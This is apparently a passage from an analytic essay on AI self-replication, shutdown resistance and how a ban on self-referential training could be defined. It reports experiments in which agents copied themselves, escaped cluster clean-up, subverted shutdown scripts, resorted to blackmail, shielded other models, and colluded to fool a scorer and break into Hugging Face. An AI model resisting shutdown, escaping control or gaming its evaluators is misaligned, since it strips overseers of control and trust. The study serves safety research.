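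Leaving out refusals also improves some models' results more than others'. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 4 of 40. Air and colleagues report that the Qwen models often objected to the break-in as "unauthorized access". A model might refuse to copy itself and agree to copy another, or the reverse, but when a prompt combines copying with a break-in, a refusal could be an objection to either.

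Outside experts have also criticised the test as too easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and doubts that the agents would do as well in a company with even moderate monitoring. The team acknowledges that its web applications had a single, easy weakness and no defences around it. This is a good reason not to read 81% as a forecast of real-world success. It matters less for comparing targets, because agents that copied themselves and agents that copied another model had the same undefended machines to break into.

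### Anthropic's tests on small devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests run on much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider an agent that spreads across badly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They argue that it would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off, though the number of copies might take days to double.

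In one test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up an inference server on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. The hardware ranged from small Nvidia boards and Apple computers to data-centre chips from Google and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Qwen3.5-9B installed Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

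Qwen3.5-9B is an open-weight model of about the same size, so the researchers can't have chosen another model for lack of access to its weights. Perhaps they wanted every agent to install the same model, which makes results easier to compare, but they still studied self-replication by having an agent install a different model.

The small model also did better when it could learn from failed attempts. 华尔街见闻 describes a harness that replaced a stuck agent with a fresh one and gave it the previous agent's error logs and notes. Over several rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% without further training. Operations agents preserve state the same way when they resume a repair from saved notes, and in both cases the target of the work is something other than the agent.

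In a second test, an agent had to spread through a network of eight machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It too installed the small Llama model on each machine. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 is over a terabyte in size and ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices could not have held it. The agent's harness travelled from machine to machine but relied on that server for its decisions, so switching the server off would have halted the spread.

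The researchers simplified the task by leaving a maintenance port open on every device with no password, so the agents hardly had to break in. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes them as calling the result an upper bound on real-world success for this reason. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* likewise reports that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can complete the sequence in such conditions, but GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that did so.

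Hardware is the obstacle in this case. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an agent running on it can easily get its own weights, but it would need a very large machine to run them on. The models that fit on cheap devices can do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when they have to combine them. The researchers also spread Google's Gemma4-26B over fifteen TV boxes that cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. Anthropic estimates that Gemma would take between 71 and 150 hours to set up one new host at that speed, and that Qwen3.5-9B would take between 28 and 51.

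Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their historical rate. This forecast extrapolates from general measures of capability, and the TV boxes would still be just as slow. If it is right, though, the same small model could both carry out the sequence and fit on the devices, so an agent would have no practical need to copy another model instead of itself.

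### The worm of June 2026

In June 2026 academic researchers described a worm, a self-spreading program, that ran open-weight language models on the machines it took over and used their output to plan further attacks. The worm therefore carried the weights of the models that did its reasoning. It did not need any company's servers to spread, so no company could stop it by closing an account.

Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* contrasts this worm with Mirai, malware from 2016 that tried default passwords and a fixed set of break-in methods on a narrow range of devices. The newer worm adapted its method of attack to each machine it encountered. The researchers confined it to an isolated network and withheld some operational details to prevent misuse.

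Of all these experiments, the worm and Palisade's Qwen runs come closest to the scenario METR described, because the model doing the work was also the model that spread. But the worm's designers chose an open-weight model because it can run anywhere, and they could later replace it with a better one. The worm would continue, although the new model would have no reason to preserve the old one. "Self" in such a worm therefore describes how its parts are arranged at a given moment.

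### Skill, access and the missing experiment

None of these experiments had one model copy both its own weights and another model's. The test would be simple enough with an open-weight model. Researchers could give Qwen3.6-27B the same harness, target machine and prompt in every run, and change only the file it had to copy. The second file could be a version of the same model trained a little further, so that the size and format were identical and the correct commands differed only in a path. Any gap in success or refusals would then come from whether the weights were the agent's own.

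There is probably little or no gap between how well agents copy themselves and how well they copy another model. The steps in Palisade's milestones require breaking into systems, moving large files and installing software, and general-purpose models used these skills on both their own weights and other models' weights. This is evidence that the skills carry over between the two tasks when an agent already has them. It is weaker evidence about training, because Air and colleagues did not train any model to replicate, so their figures don't measure how much a model rewarded for copying one target would improve at copying another.

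Copying itself can be harder for an agent than copying another model, because it may not have access to its own weights. An open-weight agent can read its own file or download a duplicate, but a closed agent would first have to get its weights out of the developer's data centre, which no agent in these experiments attempted, and then find hardware large enough to run them. Claude was the best installer in the test, but its success at installing Qwen is poor evidence that it could install itself.

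There may be ways around the barrier. Air and colleagues mention that a closed agent could train a smaller model to imitate it, or run a different model elsewhere. *Self-Replicating Language Models* explores another route, in which a model writes the code and training material that a program can use to build its offspring, so the model never needs to read its own weights. The paper's first experiments use models with at most 1.2 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of Qwen3.6-27B. Rebuilding a leading model from scratch would require a data centre.

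The barrier also blocks only the agent's access to the weights. The developer of a closed model already has them and can put a copy in a training environment at any time. A developer could therefore train a closed model to copy itself about as easily as to copy Qwen, even if the model could not access its own weights once deployed.

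## What it means for a training task to refer to the agent itself

In Palisade's experiments, the researchers had put the weight files there themselves, so nobody had to argue about which weights belonged to which model. But a legal ban on self-referential training needs a definition that still works when a developer would prefer that a task not count as self-referential.

The reward rule from the first section fits on one line:

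R(x) = 1 if x is still running at time T, and R(x) = 0 otherwise.

Here x is the target and T is the end of the exercise. If M is the model in training, the task rewards self-persistence when x is M, but M doesn't appear in the rule. When the target is a model, a scoring program can compute R by sending the target a test question at time T. The scoring programs for M and for another model could be identical except for the address they send the question to. An inspector therefore can't find self-reference in the scoring code alone and has to check which model is at that address.

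### Three meanings of "x is M"

The statement "x is M" can mean that the target file actually holds M's weights, that the developer's instructions call the target "you" or "your weights", or that M takes the target to be itself. A task can satisfy any one of these readings without the other two.

Suppose a developer puts M's weights on a simulated server under the name "billing-model" and tells M to keep the billing model available. The billing model is M, but the developer leaves this out of the instructions and M has no way to find out.

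Next, suppose the developer puts Qwen's weights on the server and tells M, "These are your weights. Keep yourself running." A settings file in the same folder names Qwen, so M concludes that the weights are not its own. This task is self-referential only in its wording.

In another version, the instructions ask M to keep "the server" up, and the server again holds Qwen's weights. But someone has left an old settings file with M's name in the folder, and M wrongly concludes from it that the server is its own. The task is then self-referential only in M's belief. M can't know the server is its own, because that is false, so a rule that required M to know the target was its own would apply only if the target really was M's.

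Philosophers have a well-known interest in how someone can believe a fact about themselves without realising it is about them. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

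"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it. Perry calls it essential because no name or description can replace it in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

In a variation, Perry sees himself in mirrors at the ends of the aisle and mistakes his reflection for another shopper. He thinks this other shopper is making the mess, and speeds up to catch him. M is in much the same position when it looks after the "billing model". If it read that the operator planned to shut the billing model down on Friday, it would presumably react as it would to the planned shutdown of any other service.

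A task can also use the right pronoun without the agent taking it to refer to itself. Perry imagines a professor who has written "My meeting starts now" on the board and believes, correctly, that the sentence will be true of him at noon. He may still be sitting in his office at noon because he hasn't noticed the time. Similarly, a model can read "keep yourself running" as a line in a role-playing exercise.

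Perry solves this by separating what a person believes from the state the person is in when believing it. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state he would express with "I", and this state explains what he does. The distinction might matter for training because rewards strengthen the tendencies that produced successful actions. A model that thought "that server must stay up" might become more protective of servers, while one that thought "I must stay up" might become more protective of itself. None of the replication experiments described so far tested this conjecture.

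Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who know every impersonal fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Each god lacks a belief of the form "I live on the tallest mountain". Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Philosophers call such first-person attitudes *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". A model could similarly have a complete inventory of a data centre, including the location of every weights file, but no information about which file was its own.

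Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explains that this account covers desires as well as beliefs. On Lewis's view, an agent wants to preserve itself, strictly speaking, if it wants to have the property of still running. That differs from wanting M to keep running, which an engineer might also want. But an agent that had only the impersonal desire, and did not realise that it was M, could resist M's shutdown just as persistently. The danger that a ban is meant to prevent therefore does not require self-awareness.

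Some philosophers deny that "I" is special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2013 that the topic is an illusion. Other sceptics treat Perry's puzzle as a case of a more general problem, in which somebody knows the same thing under two descriptions and doesn't connect them. Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that essential indexicals exist in the sense he meant. A rule about training doesn't depend on who is right, because on either view the shopper behaves differently once he makes the connection.

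### Whether models recognise themselves

A rule based on M's beliefs would require a way to tell whether M recognises itself. Researchers usually study this by showing a model a text and asking whether it wrote the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, describes this as attributing authorship without recall. The model has no memory of writing the text and has to judge from patterns in it.

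Early results conflicted on whether models can recognize their own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to do so and could become very good at it with further training. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found that models simply chose whichever answer they considered best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in a small Llama model that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

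Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, ran a larger test with ten leading models of the time. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and then every model had to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. For the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts.

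The models did no better when asked only whether they had written the text. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%, but the models averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. In its reasoning, GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it "isn't released yet". Perry's point about names applies here, since that model would not have recognized an instruction to keep GPT-5 running as being about itself.

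G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a less explicit kind of self-recognition. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words and high when it spreads probability over many. They gave each of five models answers to the same twenty prompts, some its own and some from the other four models. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

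G. and Lindsey also examined OLMo-3, whose developer has published versions from several stages of training. The base model, which had learned only to predict text, did not show the effect. The effect appeared after the developer trained the model on example answers, though at first only in text marked as the assistant's, and became stronger after reinforcement learning. A model could therefore fail to recognise itself at the start of a training run but do so by the end, which would make it hard to apply a rule based on recognition to the entire run.

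It is also unclear what such a model recognises. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It gave a probability of 85% to 88% for its own summaries, but only 5% for those the same weights had written when instructed to be a pirate. It gave about as high a probability for summaries by Llama's base model, which has different weights, as for its own. G. tested only one model, with about thirty summaries in each condition, but the results suggest that the model was recognising the voice of its usual assistant character rather than the weights that produced the text.

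None of these tests asked a model to recognise its own weights file. An agent that finds the file on a disk has to rely on names and settings, as Palisade's Qwen agents could, and a developer can change those in seconds. The developer can just as easily replace "your weights" with "the billing model" in the instructions. Of the three readings, only the factual one doesn't depend on labels the developer controls. Self-referential wording would still be worth recording because it shows what the developer was trying to teach.

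### A target that changes during training

The factual reading has its own difficulty, because training changes the weights. Let M₀ be the model before training and Mₜ the model after t steps. Suppose the developer copies M₀ into the environment at step 0 and rewards the agent for keeping that copy running. Each training step updates the agent's weights but not the copy's. At step 1,000, the copy is still M₀, but the agent is M₁₀₀₀.

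If "x is M" required the two files to match exactly, this task would stop being self-referential after the first adjustment. A developer could avoid the rule even at step 0 by changing a single number in the copy. Exact identity is a poor test even for the agent's own machinery, because large training runs often generate the attempts on separate servers, whose weights can be a few steps behind the latest version.

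A rule therefore needs a measure, d(x, Mₜ), of the distance between the target x and the agent Mₜ, and a limit, ε. The task counts as self-referential if d(x, Mₜ) ≤ ε.

The most direct measure compares the numbers in the two files. Suppose each step moves the weights by at most 0.001% of the overall size of M₀. These movements can add up to at most 1% over a run of 1,000 steps. With a limit of 2%, the copy would count as the agent for the whole run, but with a limit of 0.5%, it might stop counting halfway through, even though the developer had changed nothing about the task. A developer could also easily defeat this measure by reordering a network's internal units, which makes the file look very different number by number without changing any of the network's outputs.

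A second approach compares the models' predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to the same next word, v, and the sum runs over all possible words. The result is zero if the models agree exactly. If one model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the other gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04 (using natural logarithms). An inspector would average this over many texts. Reordering a model's internal units leaves the result at zero. However, the average depends on which texts the inspector chooses, and a separate model that had learned to imitate the agent could also score near zero.

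A rule could instead use descent, so that any file from the agent's training run counts as the agent. That would settle the example, because M₀ is an ancestor of M₁₀₀₀ however far apart they are. But it is hard to decide how far back to go. Many companies build on the same open-weight models, so if a shared ancestor were enough, a company that trained its version of Qwen to maintain a customer's version of Qwen would break the rule. Limiting descent to the run under inspection avoids this, but a developer could then evade the rule by taking the target from an earlier run. It would probably work best to count anything from the current run automatically and use a measure of distance for everything else.

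### From copying any program to copying oneself

Even with a satisfactory definition, the case for a ban is weaker if copying oneself requires no skill beyond those needed to copy other things. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 suggests this is so, because it implies that a program that can copy any program it is given can be turned into one that copies itself.

Let f be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program p and another input y. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program e that, given y, does what f does when given e and y. If f copies program p to machine y, then e copies itself to machine y.

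A program can write out its own full text by storing a description of its working part and using that description twice. It first follows the description to write out a new working part, then copies the description itself into the result. This way the program doesn't need to contain its own full text, which would have to contain the text again, and so on forever. Programmers write small programs of this kind, called quines, for fun.

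To copy itself, a program therefore needs a general ability to copy and a way to identify its own text. For an agent with access to a computer, a file path is enough to identify it. This fits the Palisade results, in which self-copying appeared no harder than copying another model.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that a self-copying program exists, but not that any particular program, such as a language model, is one. Kleene's program contains a description of itself, whereas a language model can't normally read its own weights, so an agent that copies itself has to get the path to its weights file, and permission to read it, from its environment.

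The theorem also does not cover M's inclination to copy itself. Even if M already has every skill it needs to do so, a training task that rewards it for copying itself could make it more likely to try. A ban on such tasks would have to be justified mainly by that possibility, since M can learn the skills from other training.

### Replication without copying the weights

A model can replicate without using its weights file. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Arend Hintze had small models reproduce by training their offspring from scratch. Each model had learned to recite a short text, its "genome", in response to the phrase "Let there be life!" The first genome was 1,791 bytes long. The experiment's software ran the recited text as a program, which built a new network and trained it to recite the same text. The genome served as both the instructions and the material to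 copy, much as the description does in a quine.

Hintze's software prevented the offspring from reading the parent's weights, so they could inherit only through the genome. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. The rest had errors, and in this first design any error stopped the genome from working. Hintze also asked nine leading models to write a genome of this kind, and five succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 had written the original as a coding assistant, but its provider's filter blocked a direct request for one.

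The method works much less well for a model that has learned more than its genome. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, to train a child of the same design. The child started with random weights and learned to match its parent's predictions on text the parent had generated. After 2 billion tokens, or about two days on a rented data-centre chip, most of the genomes the child generated worked, and many were exact copies. But it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on seven benchmarks, and its divergence from the parent seemed to be levelling off above zero.

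Whether the child counts as a copy depends on the measure. It inherited the genome almost perfectly but the parent's knowledge only in part, and it shares no weights with the parent because it started from random ones. A rule that compared weights would not cover it. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for a large model at present, so the omission may not matter much yet. A rule could cover it fairly easily by including any model that the agent trains to imitate itself.

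Agents that use somebody else's model are harder to deal with. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, keeps an agent's instructions, character and memories in a few text files, typically totaling about 50 kilobytes. The agent reasons by sending requests to a language model, often a commercial one on its developer's servers. To continue elsewhere, the agent would only need to copy the text files, install OpenClaw on another machine and find a way to pay for the model. Writers on AI safety warned that agents might start to spread this way. The model's weights would stay where they were, and the agent could even switch to another company's model and keep its memories.

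A ban on training models to preserve their weights and processes would not cover training them to preserve their memory files. Extending the ban to those files would cause problems, because agents save notes for good reasons. The repair agent in SRE-Marathon, for example, depends on its folder of notes. Training a model to keep such a folder safe would then count as training for self-persistence, as would much of the ordinary training for long tasks.

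Memory files can arguably be left out because they are useless without a model. If a company owns the model, it can refuse the agent's requests once it identifies them, although it may struggle to distinguish them from ordinary traffic. An open-weight model has no such safeguard, but the agent would have to start an inference server and keep it running, and a rule about weights and processes would cover training an agent to do that.

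### What Cohen's proof rules out

In the 1980s the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every computer virus without error. This may seem to imply that any attempt to check training tasks for self-replication will fail.

Cohen's proof supposes that a perfect virus detector, D, exists, and considers a program, V, that runs D on V's own text. V does nothing if D reports that it is a virus, and spreads if D reports that it is harmless. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't be perfect. V has to refer to its own text, and Kleene's theorem shows that such a program can be written. Henry Rice proved a more general result in 1951. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell which do for all possible programs.

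An inspector of a declared training run has an easier job than D. The inspector only has to judge the finite number of tasks in the run, not every program that anyone could write. D also has to avoid missed viruses and false alarms, whereas an inspector can accept some false alarms and reject any task whose target is unclear. This gives the developer a reason to write tasks that are easy to check.

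V also escapes detection by changing its behaviour in response to the verdict. The records of a finished run can't change in response to a verdict, provided the developer has preserved them honestly. And we can check whether a target lies within a set distance of the agent by a calculation on two finite files, without predicting what either model will do.

Cohen's argument is more relevant to tasks that choose their target while they run. A task might download whatever weights are at a certain address and reward the agent for keeping them in service. In general, nobody can tell from the code alone which model will be downloaded, but a log of the downloads would show it afterward. The argument is also a reason to doubt any promise that a trained model won't copy itself under any circumstances, since that is a prediction about behaviour. A ban on self-referential training doesn't require such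 a promise, but it does require the developer to declare the run.

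## How training to finish long tasks can produce self-persistence

Training an agent to finish long tasks could teach it to keep itself running, even if the training never mentions the agent, because it can't finish a task if somebody has switched it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself unless its designers take care to prevent this. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot may have no wish to survive, but it can't bring the coffee if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Survival is then an instrumental goal, a goal that is useful for reaching another. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same instrumental ones.

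If this also happens when developers train agents by trial and reward, a ban based only on the target of each task will miss an important source of self-persistence.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone stops the agent. If nothing else can go wrong, the agent has about a 37% chance of finishing (0.99^100). Disabling the stop mechanism at the start raises that to 100%, and the gain is larger for longer tasks.

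| Steps in the task | Chance of finishing with the stop in place | Chance with the stop disabled | Share of interference the scorer must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 100% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

The last column is based on a scoring rule that gives 1 point for finishing and 0 if it detects that the agent disabled the stop. If the rule detects a share q of these attempts, disabling the stop earns 1 − q points on average, while leaving it alone earns 0.99ⁿ on a task of n steps. Disabling the stop therefore earns a higher average score whenever q is less than 1 − 0.99ⁿ. On a ten-step task, detecting one attempt in ten is enough to remove the incentive, but on a 500-step task the rule has to detect nearly all of them.

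The 37% and 100% figures matter for training only if the reward does not depend on how the agent avoided the stop. Most of the argument relies on this assumption, which is realistic for any scoring rule based only on the final state of a service.

The calculation also assumes that a stopped agent earns nothing. This is false in Incident-Arena, the benchmark that ends the agent's process before taking the last measurement, because the agent gets credit for the repair it leaves behind. An agent also loses less when it stops if a successor can continue the work from saved notes.

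Finally, the agent has to be able to affect whether it is stopped during training. If a time limit runs on a machine that the agent can't reach, no attempt avoids it, so the reward can't favour attempts that do. Long tasks could then produce self-persistence only indirectly. The agent might learn a general habit of getting around obstacles, and later treat a shutdown as one.

### Models that got around a shutdown script

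Palisade Research tested this directly in 2025 by giving a model a series of simple maths problems, which the model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request would run a script to shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

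The journal version of the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete the task. The models often gave this reason themselves, according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*.

Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and to prioritize this over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance mostly fell but did not disappear, and that Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) than when it was in the user's message.

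Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the instructions were the problem. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt the test in several versions and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each.

| Version of the test | Episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
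| Instruction that allowing it takes precedence over the maths | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original wording, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates the amount of sabotage because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over at least 500 episodes each.

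Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning mentioned needing to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those episodes, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive and points more to accidents from unclear instructions than to a model with its own agenda.

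This reply weakens the claim that the models valued survival for its own sake, but not the instrumental argument, which doesn't require a drive to survive. Gemini resisted when shutdown would have kept it from finishing the task and complied once its answers were submitted, as the instrumental argument predicts for an agent that cares only about finishing.

In the discussion under the post, one of the investigators distinguished a model that resists a shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a model that has acquired a lasting tendency to preserve itself. He was much less worried about the first, because developers could tell it that shutdown takes precedence. His critic replied that a model is about as dangerous if it works out anew in every session that staying on is useful, and that nobody can write an instruction against every bad thing a goal might lead to. The critic's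 case is harder for a training ban to address, because the training records may contain no task that taught the model to protect itself.

Some results fit the task explanation less well. TRT World reports that Palisade saw more resistance when it told models "you will never run again". One participant in the same discussion quoted an Anthropic study in which most models still used blackmail to avoid replacement when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would share their priorities. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others argued that losing them would be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

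*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results, excluding those for the most resistant model, are evidence against widespread resistance. It also doubts that such tests can support a prediction that future systems will resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic.

Two later studies, both covered in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), give conflicting evidence. A Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving sabotage dropped to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses' prompts almost never contain such language. This again suggests that the sabotage came from pursuing the task. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model,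 with which it had a good history, in 99.7% of trials, even though their prompts contained nothing about the importance of finishing a task. Because Gemini was protecting a different model, this wasn't self-preservation, though an operator would object to it just as much.

### Agents that were the service in their care

In the shutdown tests, the maths problems were separate from the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed that separation in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* by telling an agent that it was itself a service on a Kubernetes cluster, and that its main job was to keep its core service continuously available. They warned it that the cluster was short of resources and might scale services down, in which case it should take "appropriate measures". Their instructions didn't mention copying.

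An automated process then began to remove running copies of the agent's service. The agent could ask Kubernetes for more copies within the same deployment, which is the record of what Kubernetes should run and how many copies to keep. But the process kept removing copies from that deployment. Creating a new deployment worked, because the process wasn't removing copies from it. Zhang and colleagues call this an escape and also count it as completing the task.

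Each of 21 models had ten trials, with a model's reasoning mode on and off counted as two models. Eighteen made at least one new copy in at least one trial, and seven escaped at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in seven of its ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. Many others never tried creating a new deployment and kept enlarging the old one while the process shrank it.

For the open-weight models, a copy included the weights. For Claude, GPT and Gemini it included only the harness and its settings.

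*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same laboratory, gives the same figures for the same models. It describes the same experiment, so it adds no independent confirmation, but it includes the agents' commands. One agent first requested eleven copies, then created a second deployment from the same software and added "backup" to the name. Another called its new deployment "high-availability" and, after creating it successfully, issued the same command again.

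An engineer looking after a web shop might well have done the same and chosen the same names. The agent carried out its instructions and preserved itself with a single command, so we can't tell from its behaviour which it was trying to do. To find out, researchers would have to put the agent on a separate machine and give it the same instructions about a web shop. If it saved the shop from the cuts just as often, we would have no need to suppose that it cared about itself. Zhang and colleagues made the agent the service in both of their settings, so they have no such comparison.

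They do offer two other reasons to suspect a survival motive, neither strong. In the first setting, where the agent only had to cope with a surge in traffic, Claude Sonnet 4 never made more copies than it needed. Under the cuts, it made too many in nine out of ten trials. Zhang and colleagues attribute such shifts to the threat to the agent's existence. But a cautious engineer would also have an ordinary reason to run extra copies of a service that keeps losing them.

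The other reason comes from a variation on the traffic task. When the instructions forbade the agent to use any cluster resources, o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine. With an added warning that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement, it copied itself in three. Zhang and colleagues describe a "concerning tendency" to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under either instruction. The paper's table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in every trial under both, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied.

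Some failures show how loosely these agents connected the instructions with themselves. One agent running on Qwen3-8B picked the alphabetically first deployment instead of its own and scaled up an unrelated service.

A ban on self-referential tasks would cover training in this set-up, but a developer could comply by moving the agent to another machine and leaving a web shop on the cluster in its place. The agent would still learn to put a service beyond the reach of the operator's clean-up process. Whether it would later do the same for itself depends on how well that training generalizes.

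### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the required way. Many agents therefore had an impossible task.

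About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another on an improvised message board made of folder names in OpenAI's internal software package store. They soon worked out how to compute the flags without attacking anything, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way. Hundreds of them looked for a way to fool the scorer, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI likewise calls the break-in a byproduct of the models trying to solve the evaluation.

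An agent determined to survive would have avoided much of what these agents did. Some volunteered to take down the software they were meant to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place, though they would almost certainly fail their own task if this didn't work. Others left scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. One of these agents noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. Some tried to force a reset of their own container, the sealed environment in which an agent runs, to wipe incriminating records. The reset would also have returned their memory to an earlier state.

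When a new agent appeared with the same task and much more budget left, the agent that started the message board sent over its notes so the new agent could continue the research, much as an engineer hands over work at the end of a shift.

Agents protected their runs while the runs could still earn a score. The agent that had proposed the reporting scripts removed its own before submitting, because it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10% and saw little to gain. Recruiters for the dangerous experiments looked for agents near the end of their budgets, and told one that it had no score left to lose. By the earlier calculation, continuing to run was worth only what it added to these agents' chance of passing, so it was worth nothing to an agent that had already lost its score.

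The agents were fairly determined to keep other things going. Two of them agreed to watch a doctored file for each other and restore it if it vanished, so that the file would survive if either agent crashed. In June, during an earlier run of the same test, an agent had used stolen administrator rights to create a lasting user account on the software store. Security specialists would call the account persistence in MITRE's sense, but it preserved access to a machine, not the agent itself.

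This evidence has gaps. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable. The incident also did not test how the agents would respond to a shutdown they expected. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and METR saw no sign that they had expected it.

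Some of the earliest warnings came from training. OpenAI reports that on 8 May it unintentionally set an agent in a training run an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet from files on the internet without internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to break through the software store to get online. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking if anyone had a database file it needed, and the first message board grew from notes like these. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI says that the agents in the July incident "rarely 'gave up'" and that some took greater risks as they spent more effort on reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* reports that OpenAI counts persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among four patterns behind the agents' behaviour.

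Training on long tasks may have taught the models to behave like this, but no one has shown that it did. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. To find out, researchers would have to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain models with parts of the data removed, as METR proposes in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

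### What a ban on self-referential tasks would let through

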